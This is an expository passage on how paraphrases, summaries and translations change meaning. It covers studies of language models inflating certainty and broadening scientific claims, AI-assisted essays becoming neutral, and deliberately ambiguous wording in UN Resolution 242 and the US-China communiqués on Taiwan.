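An assistant summarizing "a former colleague told me" might therefore work out who the colleague is, but as with Lane's gender in the Korean novel, that doesn't entitle it to include the detail. Leaving out the name may not be enough to hide someone's identity. If a journalist quotes "an official who attended Tuesday's meeting", and two of the six officials there were women, a summary that adds "she" narrows the possible sources from six to two.

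A cautious assistant could replace the whole description with "a person" in its summary. This would protect the official better, but readers could no longer tell that the claim comes from someone who was in the room. If the journalist and the source agreed on the original description, the assistant should normally keep it and add nothing that narrows it.

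## Cautious findings that become firmer in paraphrases and summaries

A radiology report described extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease, as one of several possible explanations. The small language model Qwen3 8B stated in its paraphrase that COPD was the cause. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the patient for COPD too soon.

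The radiologist presumably left the diagnosis open because the image did not settle it, and English grammar did not require the model to choose one. The researchers call it certainty distortion when a rewrite that should have kept a text's meaning makes the text sound more certain or less certain.

### Comparing two texts for certainty

If a function *c* gave every text a certainty score between 0 and 1, the change in a single rewrite would be

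δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(original)

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the original, and a negative δ means that it sounds less sure. The certainty distortion (CD) of a whole set of rewrites is the share in which certainty changed at all:

CD = (rewrites with δ ≠ 0) / (all rewrites)

The researchers also count upward and downward changes separately. CD does not depend on whether the claim is true, so a rewrite that turns "may" into "does" counts as distorted even if later research proves the claim right.

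Estimating δ is the hard part. Earlier tools scored each text separately, and they gave nearly full marks to any fairly confident sentence. One of them gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested the importance" of something, and 0.999 to a version in which the findings "strongly support" it. Belem and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, to compare the two texts directly:

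1. The judge receives the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with no label showing which is which.
2. It reasons about the words in each text that signal certainty or doubt, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B".
3. It repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order, because LLM judges often favour a text for its position.
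4. If both answers favour the same text, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

The judge contradicted itself on 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and task, and the researchers counted none of those pairs as distorted.

To check the judge against human readers, the researchers had 129 people each compare 20 pairs from a set of 240. The people agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was about 0.25, a common problem discussed in the section on measurement. The researchers then correlated each person's answers with the average of everyone else's. The correlation was 0.34 for the average person and 0.47 for the judge. The judge is therefore better than one randomly chosen reader at predicting how a typical reader will take a sentence, but it will still often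 differ from the consensus on a particular pair.

An early version of the judge was also tested on sentence pairs with known answers. It detected the change in 99 of 100 sentences that other models had made less certain and in 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. Some of those 13 may contain real differences, since the researchers often disagreed about such pairs. A false-alarm rate near 13% matters little when the measured distortion rate is 75%, but it could account for all of a measured rate of 12.5%.

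### How often models change certainty

Belem and colleagues tested five models on 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. They chose half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased all of this text, and also rewrote the scientific findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the original.

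| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of these changes were slight. When the researchers counted only the pairs for which the judge answered "clearly", the rates for news-style rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. An older classifier also detected less distortion than the judge, with rates of 29% to 42% for news-style rewriting and 3% to 13% for the X-ray sentences. The measured rate of distortion depends heavily on the measuring tool and on how small a change counts.

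The direction of the changes is more consistent. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and increases also outnumbered decreases in most of the stricter counts. But GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

Hedged sentences fared worse than these averages suggest. Among the least certain quarter of the scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the sentences sound surer. Among the most certain quarter, the same models made only 20% to 50% sound less sure. Some imbalance within each group is unavoidable, because very tentative sentences can hardly become more tentative and very confident ones can hardly become more confident. That limit applies equally to both groups, so it doesn't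 explain why the models firmed up tentative sentences more often than they softened confident ones.

In one paraphrase, Gemini changed a finding that the happiness from having a child "may be" strongest the first time into a statement that it "is" strongest. In another, Claude Haiku changed a factor that "appears to be" significant in antibiotic decisions into one that heavily influences them. Claude also made the opposite error, over-neutralizing, when it weakened the scientists' claim of "remarkable efficacy" for a way of delivering cancer drugs to a statement that the system "shows promise".

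#### Did the instructions invite the changes?

The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the text, which discouraged the models from leaving hedges unchanged. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray sentences had no such instruction, and every model distorted those sentences less. Belem and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. A model's training data may include a general scientific claim in more confident wording, but it includes nothing about this particular patient's lungs. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

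The news prompt required a different genre, and journalists also drop hedges. The researchers used the same judge to compare the scientific findings with news sentences that people had written about them. Certainty had changed in 23.9% of these sentences, about half the rate of the best model and a third of the rate of the worst. The journalists had different instructions and often more context, so this was not a controlled comparison. The researchers had also kept only findings whose news versions closely matched them, which may have made the journalists look more faithful than usual.

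Shortening explains part of the increase in certainty, because shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer than the original. But even when a news-style rewrite was within one word of the original length, several models raised certainty about half the time.

#### Larger models

The researchers repeated the news and X-ray paraphrasing tasks with larger models from three of the developers. They report total distortion and upward changes, and subtracting the upward changes from the total gives the downward changes.

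| Model | News style: raised | News style: lowered | X-ray: raised | X-ray: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
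| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger models were not reliably better. Claude improved with size on the news task, but GPT did not, and the X-ray results showed no steady trend. Some of the larger models are also newer versions, so size is not the only difference.

GPT-5.4 did not show a general bias toward certainty. It lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when writing news, but raised certainty almost six times as often as it lowered it when paraphrasing X-ray sentences. A user who knows only that a model tends to overstate cannot correct for this, because the same model may understate in the next task.

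#### Whole documents

The researchers also had the five original models paraphrase 500 academic abstracts, summarize each in a sentence, and rewrite 800 full X-ray findings. For these tasks, the judge matched each claim in the new text to its counterpart in the original and compared their certainty. In the academic texts, models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the medical texts, they changed only 2% to 5%. These figures exclude claims that the models left out. The researchers have not tested this version of the judge against human readers, so the results are less reliable than those for single sentences.

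### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Text often goes through more than one rewrite. Someone may paste an AI summary into an email, and the recipient's assistant may then summarize the email. To imitate such a chain, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

Most of the distortion in scientific findings came in the first rewrite and then levelled off, but it kept growing in X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences that became more certain grew by 13 to 20 percentage points, while the share that became less certain hardly changed.

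One chain began with a report that there "could be" small collections of fluid around the lungs. In a later version they "may be present", and in the last they "are present". Each new wording could pass as a synonym for the one before. In another chain, a cloudy area at first "could represent" early pneumonia. In a later version the image "suggested" tissue changes, and in the last it "evidenced" them.

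Once a paraphrase drops a hedge, the next paraphrase has no hedge to keep, so errors in that direction tend to last. The researchers saw this when they charted individual sentences from the X-ray reports. Sentences that had become more certain rarely went back, while those that had become less certain often became more certain later.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific findings, so there were more hedges to lose. That might explain why distortion kept growing in the X-ray set but not in the scientific findings. However, the researchers deliberately picked uncertain sentences for the X-ray set, and the two sets also differ in subject and prompt wording.

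AI systems that store notes about earlier conversations face a similar risk, because they may later present a colleague's guess to the user as a fact. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) studies how a speaker's degree of confidence can survive when a system compresses its memory. It proposes changing how the system records what it heard, and its title indicates that explicit wording matters more than longer notes. A note such as "Dana thinks the launch may slip, not confirmed" is more likely to preserve the doubt than "launch may slip", which expresses it only through the word "may".

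### Asking the model to keep the hedge

Users can ask the model to keep a finding as tentative as the original. Belem and colleagues added instructions to their prompts for the scientific findings, first to preserve the meaning, then not to hallucinate, and then to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

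The first two instructions reduced upward and downward changes about equally, and only the explicit mention of certainty brought the two into balance. Balance helps someone who wants a fair overall picture from hundreds of rewritten findings, but not a patient with one report. If the rate for scientific findings applies, that patient's rewrite still has roughly a 40% chance of sounding either more certain or less certain than the original.

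The combined prompt for paraphrases was also contradictory, because it still included an instruction to avoid copying phrases. A prompt to keep every "may", "suggests" and "appears" might work much better, but the researchers did not try one. They suggest showing the model examples of faithful rewrites, or generating several rewrites and having a second model reject those that change the certainty.

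That last idea depends on the second model noticing the change, and a fluent rewrite may hide it. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) plants a changed commitment in a passage and tests whether a checker approves the edited sentence more readily when the prose around it has also been reworded. A person checking a rewrite has the same difficulty, because a missing "may" is easier to spot when it is the only change than when every word differs.

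### Why models change certainty

One possible explanation is that models firm up claims they already accept and soften those they doubt. To test this, Belem and colleagues measured how strongly each model supported or opposed each scientific claim, then compared these scores with the changes in its rewrites. The correlation was about −0.1, which is close to zero and opposite to the predicted direction. Prior belief alone therefore doesn't explain the distortion. The test does not rule out an influence from familiar phrasing, because a model could have picked up a more confident wording of a claim without endorsing it.

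Models normally choose each word partly at random. When the researchers made them always choose the most likely word, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly toward firmer claims. So chance doesn't explain the lost hedges either, and the models seem to give firmer wording a higher probability.

Models may also have learned the habits of each genre. Science journalists often prefer strong verbs to hedges, and four of the five models began news-style rewrites with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". Radiologists, by contrast, have established ways of grading their uncertainty. These habits could explain why the rates of inflation were high for news and lower for medicine, but not why inflation also occurred in plain paraphrases, which named no genre. Another possible cause is the later stage of training, discussed in the section on training, in which developers reward the answers that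 people prefer.

### Broader claims that keep their hedges

A summary can overstate a finding without sounding more certain if it widens the claim's scope, meaning the people, conditions and times it covers. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study", which becomes "The treatment is effective". This change extends a claim about the patients in one study to patients in general.

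Scope and certainty can change separately, as in these invented rewrites of "The drug may have helped patients in this trial":

| What changed | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Certainty only | The drug helped patients in this trial. |
| Scope only | The drug may help patients. |
| Both | The drug helps patients. |

The Utrecht example summarizes a 2025 study of scope by Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a claim:

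- **Dropping the quantity or group:** a result about certain participants becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "children like sweets". Linguists call such unquantified statements generics.
- **Moving from past to present:** what happened in a study becomes what happens generally.
- **Turning a finding into advice:** a result that supports a diet becomes a recommendation that patients should follow it.

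Across all the models, a summary had about twice the odds of containing such a claim as the abstract it summarized. Summaries from six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and left out the doses, the period and the placebo.

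Many of the broadened claims still contained hedges. According to one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. In ChatGPT's summary, the results "suggest" that coffee "does not" significantly increase such heartbeats. The summary is more tentative than the abstract, but its present tense extends the finding beyond the study's participants, so a check only for lost hedges would have missed the change.

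#### Accuracy prompts that backfired

Peters and Chin-Yee prompted models with a plain request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many texts contained a broad claim when models summarized 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | – |
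| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Across all the models given the accuracy request, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better with it. The researchers speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, just as trying not to think of a pink elephant tends to bring one to mind, but they did not test this. In the later study of certainty, a similar instruction not to hallucinate did no such harm. Neither request states that "in this study" is part of the claim, and a model could make every broad statement in the table without inventing a fact.

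The least random setting also had opposite effects in the two studies. It cut the odds of a broad claim by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but increased certainty distortion in the study by Belem and colleagues. The models and tasks differed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a user can't assume that a setting that keeps claims from broadening will also preserve hedges. A model that does well on one measure may also do poorly on the other. Claude models were the most faithful in the study of scope, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest rates of certainty distortion in news writing.

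The scope study also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of containing a broad claim were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

#### How readers take the different wordings

*Generics in science communication*, a follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), shows that readers also distinguish scope from credibility. The researchers gave 18 scientific conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and collected 100 sets of answers from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion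 applied and how credible it was.

Overall, readers thought past-tense and hedged versions applied less widely than generics, by about a third of a point. They found hedged versions a little less credible than generics, but past-tense versions slightly more credible, by only 0.05 points. This suggests that a writer can limit a claim to one study without losing readers' trust. Laypeople thought the conclusions applied more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so a generic that a specialist reads cautiously may mislead a patient.

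The researchers also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the bare generic. DeepSeek's choices were mostly similar, but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. In one answer, its stated reason was that hedging can "dilute the message". These answers fit the pattern in the summaries, but they don't prove that the model applies the same preference when it summarizes.

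#### Is an abstract the right standard?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post on the 2025 study, Grawitch accepts that models loosen the wording of abstracts but questions whether this is an error. Abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious texts scientists write. The same scientists generalize much more freely in their discussion sections, where they interpret their results, and people who ask for a summary often want some of that interpretation. In his view, the study measures how closely models follow a text, not whether they exaggerate the evidence.

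Peters and Chin-Yee anticipated part of this. They did not judge whether the broader claims were justified, and they argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get one with the same scope as the original. Their comparison with expert summaries shows that a summary can be useful without broadening the article's claims, though Grawitch points out that those experts were writing for doctors, a special audience.

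Fidelity to the text is the right test for deliberate vagueness, because an author who limits a claim on purpose loses that limit when a summary broadens it, even if the broader claim turns out to be true. But some limits in an abstract are not deliberate. Leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense, so "was effective" may reflect house style, while "among youths with type 2 diabetes" states whom the researchers studied. Dropping the group therefore does more damage than changing the tense, but a simple count of broad claims treats the two alike.

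The results may also be out of date, since the newest models in the study date from early 2025. When Grawitch ran the study's three prompts on the study itself with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the broad claims did not reliably appear. He calls this an anecdotal check, and one article is not enough to show that the problem is gone.

### When AI makes writing less definite

AI help can also leave a text vaguer than its writer intended. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models summarizing medical evidence sometimes overstated results and sometimes misrepresented the evidence by introducing ambiguity. The clearest example outside medicine is *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), in which Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness.

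The researchers randomly assigned 45 participants to write alone and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of these 55, 28 used it little or not at all, and 27 had it write much of the text. An LLM judge then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among those who wrote alone. This is a relative difference, so if 20% of the essays written alone were neutral, for example, about 34% of the heavy users' essays would be.

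Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. If the model had replaced a firm opinion with a balanced survey of both sides, many of them apparently did not mind or did not notice.

The study cannot show that the model caused all of the difference. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but the group with access would include both heavy users and people who never used the model.

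The radiologist who writes "could be" makes a weak claim, while a neutral essay that lists arguments on both sides may make no claim at all. When a model rewrites an essay, it can make the wording of every sentence more confident and still remove the essay's position. A measure that compares the certainty of matching claims would not detect this, because the removed claim has no match in the rewrite.

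In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues removed the writers' choice. They had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, using an expert's comments. The models' revisions changed the meaning much more than the students' own revisions had, as measured by text similarity. The edits tended to favour self-driving cars, whatever the student had argued, rather than drift toward neutrality as before. So models do not always make arguments vaguer or findings firmer.

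Such changes also occurred when a model was asked only for corrections. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their disadvantages. A Claude Haiku model, told to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The new conclusion sounds more certain than the student's, but the reason given now supports the opposite view.

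## A United Nations resolution and other agreements worded to stay open

A mistranslated agreement between governments is harder to correct than a rewrite that drops a student's "perhaps", because the governments may disagree about what the original means and may have chosen the wording for that reason. Diplomats call such wording constructive ambiguity. *Constructive ambiguity and risk management in bilingual foreign-affairs texts* (Hu and Pym, 2019) describes it as a text that people interpret differently but still agree on.

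The best-known example is a clause about territory that Israel captured in the war of June 1967: the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. On 22 November, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted a British draft as *Resolution 242 (1967)*. It sets out two principles for a lasting peace. The first is "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The second includes the right of every state in the area to live "within secure and recognized boundaries". The preamble emphasizes "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war".

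The withdrawal clause does not specify whether Israel should leave all of the captured territory or only part of it.

### The same clause in French, Spanish and Russian

The lawyer Shabtai Rosenne compared the language versions, as Rosenne (1971), in *On Multi-lingual Interpretation*.

| Language | Wording | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| English | *from territories occupied* | leaves "all" or "some" open |
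| French | *des territoires occupés* | from the occupied territories |
| Spanish | *de los territorios que ocuparon* | from the territories that they occupied |
| Russian | *s territorii, okkupirovannykh* | from territories, or from the territories, occupied |

Russian has no articles, so its version stays open without any effort by the translator. Chinese, the fifth official language, has none either. The Spanish version is plainly definite. Rosenne mentions a change in the Spanish text and thinks it probably followed a remark by Argentina's delegate. The delegate was the only Spanish speaker on the Council and had wanted a clearer clause.

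The French caused the most argument. English can use a plural noun with no article, but French normally needs one: *les* for "the", or *des* for an indefinite plural, roughly "some". In this clause "from" is *de*, which combines with the two articles differently:

- *de* + *les territoires* becomes *des territoires*, "from the territories"
- *de* + *des territoires* becomes *de territoires*, "from territories"

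*Des* can be the indefinite article in other sentences, but here it reads as "from the", because *retrait* ("withdrawal") needs *de* before the place. If *des* were only an article, the clause would have no word for "from". Ruth Lapidoth, an Israeli professor of international law, disagrees, arguing in *Security Council Resolution 242* that *des* is ambiguous because it can also be the indefinite article.

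French grammar did allow an alternative to *des*. Elsewhere in the French text, "the establishment of demilitarized zones" is *la création de zones démilitarisées*, with *de* alone. Yet Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official in 1967, recalled that when the British and American governments complained, they were told that French "offered no other solution". That claim is grammatically wrong but has some merit, because many readers would take *retrait de territoires occupés* to mean withdrawal from certain territories and not others, which leans toward Israel's position much as *des* leans the other way. A translator could write "from all or some of the territories", but that draws attention to what the English leaves open, as "either two or more than two brothers" does.

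The first half of the clause shows how routinely French adds an article. "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces" has no "the", while the French has *retrait des forces armées israéliennes*, "withdrawal of the Israeli armed forces". This supports Lapidoth's view that the second *des* is just idiomatic French. But the same phrase also weakens her case, because the English omits "the" there too and clearly doesn't mean that only some of the forces should leave.

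### Who wanted the clause open

Clearer drafts had already failed. In July 1967 a Latin American draft demanding full withdrawal won a majority in the General Assembly but not the required two-thirds. The Canadian law professor Michael Lynk writes in *Conceived in Law* that the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on a similar text, which Arab diplomats rejected because it acknowledged Israel's right to exist without addressing the rights of Palestinian refugees. He adds that Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, opposed it because it required Israel to return all the captured land.

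In late October Eban reviewed a new American draft and insisted that the withdrawal clause contain neither "the" nor "all". Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, borrowed that clause for his own draft and combined it with the principle against acquiring territory by war, which came from the other drafts. He pointed to the indefinite wording when he lobbied the Americans and Israelis, and stressed the principle when he lobbied the Arab, Soviet and non-aligned delegations. Israel's ambassador to the UN later reported that Caradon had tried to insert "the" and that the Americans and Israelis had refused.

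The omission was therefore deliberate on the Israeli and American side, and Caradon accepted it to get a resolution that could pass. The verbatim record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Mideast situation* (1967), shows that several governments that voted for the resolution would have preferred to remove the ambiguity.

Before the vote, India's delegate said that he understood the draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories" and that his vote depended on this. Caradon replied that each delegation spoke only for itself and that only the resolution would bind them. After the vote, Eban objected that the Indian delegate was reading into the resolution words that the drafters had "deliberately and not accidentally excluded" to avoid prejudicing anyone's negotiating position. The Soviet delegate endorsed India's interpretation. The American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said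 that he had voted for the draft and not for "each and every speech".

Both interpretations were on record in the Council, and everyone there knew that others read the text the opposite way. They agreed on the words and left the dispute to later negotiations. The hints that Pinker and colleagues describe are different, because they work by keeping the speaker's meaning off the record.

The French version unsettled that arrangement before the meeting ended. Armand Bérard, the French delegate, would have liked a more explicit resolution in several places, but he was satisfied on withdrawal because, he said, the French text was as authentic as the English and "leaves no room for any ambiguity". At the end of the meeting, Eban announced that he would send his government only the original English.

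A translation of Bérard's own speech then became part of the argument. In the English record, he tells the Council that *des territoires occupés* "indisputably corresponds" to "occupied territories". Lapidoth cites this to support her view that the French requires no more than the English. But Lynk quotes the original French, *ce qui donne une interprétation indiscutable*, "which gives an indisputable interpretation". In that version, Bérard seems to claim that the French resolves the ambiguity in the English.

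### The two legal readings

Lapidoth concludes that the resolution does not require full withdrawal, since the drafters considered the words "all" and "the" and left both out. She adds that "secure and recognized boundaries" would be pointless if Israel had to return to the prewar lines. She reads the preamble as forbidding annexation but allowing a state that fought in self-defence to occupy land until the parties make peace. In her view, the resolution recommends that the parties negotiate a withdrawal and does not fix how far it should go.

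Lynk concludes that the resolution does require full withdrawal. He argues that international law bars states from acquiring territory by war, even in self-defence, so anything short of complete withdrawal breaches that principle. He also borrows a comparison from another lawyer, John McHugo, with the resolution's call for free navigation "through international waterways in the area". That phrase also omits "all" and "the", but a reader acting in good faith would not take it to cover only some of the waterways. As further support, Lynk points out that Israel later returned the whole of Sinai under its peace treaty with Egypt, and that in 2004 the International Court of Justice described all the captured Palestinian territories as occupied.

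Lapidoth and Lynk also treat the French text differently. Lapidoth thinks an ambiguous French text should be read in line with a clear English one, particularly since Britain wrote the draft in English and ten of the fifteen members used English in the Council. Lynk thinks the English text is the ambiguous one and that full withdrawal is the meaning that fits both. *The Authoritativeness of the English and French Texts* (1977), a law journal note, rejects any general priority for English, since both were working languages of the Council. It also argues that searching the debates for the Council's intention on total withdrawal is fruitless, because they do not reveal one.

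The verbatim record supports that doubt. Lynk counts eight delegations that explicitly read the resolution as requiring full withdrawal, but only five clearly did so that day: India, Nigeria, Mali, Bulgaria and the Soviet Union. Ethiopia's delegate called full withdrawal imperative without claiming that the text required it. Argentina's delegate complained that the clause was not clear enough, and Brazil's restated the principle against conquest but allowed for border changes by free agreement. Lapidoth also oversimplifies the drafting history. She treats the drafts demanding complete withdrawal as rejected, but the Council never voted on the ones before it, and those in the General Assembly won simple majorities.

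Both readings allow the parties to agree on border changes. India's delegate accepted mutual adjustments, and Caradon later wrote that he had too, as long as they were small. The readings differ mainly on whether Israel would have to bargain for any land it kept or the Arab states for any land they got back.

### One English verb and two Chinese ones

The negotiators of Resolution 242 argued over its open wording before they voted. The trouble in the American agreements with China on Taiwan came from a Chinese translation that senior American officials had not seen.

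President Nixon's visit to China in 1972 produced the Shanghai Communiqué. In the English text, given in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025), the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. In a second communiqué, which established diplomatic relations from 1 January 1979, the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it.

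For "acknowledges", the 1972 Chinese text uses *rènshidào* and the 1979 text uses *chéngrèn*. *Rènshidào* means to realize or be aware of. A government can be aware of a claim and still reject it, so the verb commits the United States to very little. *Chéngrèn* means to admit or recognize, and is the ordinary verb for recognizing a government. The 1979 Chinese text also uses it for "recognizes", so the contrast between the two English verbs disappears. A Chinese reader can conclude that the United States accepted Beijing's claim to Taiwan just as it accepted Beijing's government.

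Even the stronger verb, *chéngrèn*, leaves open whether the United States agrees with China. The object of the verb is "the Chinese position", and a state might admit that China holds a position without sharing it.

Michel Oksenberg, a China specialist on the White House staff, reported the change two days after relations began. He explained in his memo, *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (Oksenberg, 1979), that he and his colleagues had worked only from the English text and had never seen the Chinese version. An American diplomat in Beijing had noticed the new verb on 15 December, the day the communiqué came out. The diplomat's office did not alert Washington, partly because the Chinese assured it that the change had no significance and several dictionaries in the office supported this. Secrecy and the approaching announcement also contributed.

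Oksenberg expected some linguists to object that *chéngrèn* was stronger than the English wording, and he prepared three answers. First, both governments had negotiated in English, and the English text had not changed. Second, the United States had signed nothing, and the English text expressed the American view. Third, Britain's communiqué with China also used *chéngrèn*, which the British translated as "acknowledge". Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, wrote "Yes" beside the second answer.

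The American government still relies on the English verb "acknowledges." The Congressional Research Service explained in August 2025 that the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position but does not endorse it. Some resolutions then before Congress would have restated that distinction, while another urged the president to abandon the one-China policy and recognize Taiwan as an independent country.

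#### Why neither side has forced the issue

The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010), an opinion column, suggests that the two countries might not have been able to establish relations without the ambiguity. Widmaier, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Diplomacy and Ambiguity*, credit Henry Kissinger's ambiguous language with making the shift in relations possible. That explains why the negotiators chose ambiguous wording, but not why the wording lasted once everyone knew that the Chinese and English differed.

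Hu and Pym compare three explanations. The first is linguistic. "Recognize" can be a performative, a verb that carries out an act when the right person says it, as "I promise" does. A translation may only report the act, or may carry out a different one, so two language versions may commit a state to different things. The second explanation is political, and holds that ambiguity traps the overconfident. Its example is the legend of King Croesus, who was too proud to notice that an oracle's prophecy was ambiguous and lost his kingdom.

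Hu and Pym favour a third explanation, in which both sides are managing risk. A clear sentence about Taiwan would force one government to give way in public or break off relations. The open sentence may lead the two governments to clash over its meaning later, but they share that risk, and both gain from the relationship in the meantime. Hu and Pym therefore expect both sides to keep the ambiguity for as long as both benefit from trade.

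This account explains better than the others why the mismatch has lasted, since it does not assume that either government is confused about it. The prediction about trade is harder to assess. The United States reaffirmed its one-China policy in July 2025 after years of tariff disputes, but the two countries were still trading heavily, and both also had an obvious interest in avoiding a war.

### How language models translate diplomatic speech

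Recent studies have compared language models with the translators and interpreters who work for governments and the UN. The most relevant, Gao and Wang's *A tale of two 'contexts'* (2026), concerns obligation and responsibility. Gao and Wang took 16 speeches that Chinese representatives gave at the UN General Assembly between 2008 and 2023 and compared the UN interpreters' English with translations by ChatGPT-4o. The prompts included the speaker's position, the audience, the year and the political background, according to Asia Research News' *Lingnan University study*.

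ChatGPT-4o used "must" and the passive voice more often than the interpreters, who preferred "should" and "need to". For one sentence about the pandemic, the interpreter began "We need to enhance", while ChatGPT-4o wrote that joint prevention and control "must be strengthened". The interpreters also added more pronouns. For example, the interpreter called vaccination "our powerful weapon", while ChatGPT-4o called vaccines "a powerful weapon".

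Gao and Wang conclude that the model translates literally and dilutes the speaker's ideological position, and they criticize its passives for hiding who should act. But Chinese speakers often leave out the subject, as in the Japanese example about the unsent document. If the Chinese sentence did not name anyone, the interpreter's "we" specified who should act when the speaker had not, while the model's passive left this open. The model's preference for "must" is more worrying, because it can turn an appeal into a demand. Whether it does depends on the original wording, since Chinese has both milder and stronger words for obligation.

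The interpreters' versions are not a neutral standard either. *Reconstructing solidarity discourse through conference interpreting* (2024) found that UN interpreters amplified the theme of solidarity in speeches, and it describes this "editing" as ideological intervention. When a model's output differs from an interpreter's, the model may have missed something the speaker meant or left out something the interpreter added.

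The result was clearer for metaphors. ChatGPT-4o reduced 52.63% of culturally specific ones to their plain meaning. In one sentence, the interpreter kept the image of passengers "in the same boat", while the model wrote only about working together for mutual benefit. That image can leave open what each passenger owes the others, though Gao and Wang studied the metaphors' rhetorical force, not their vagueness.

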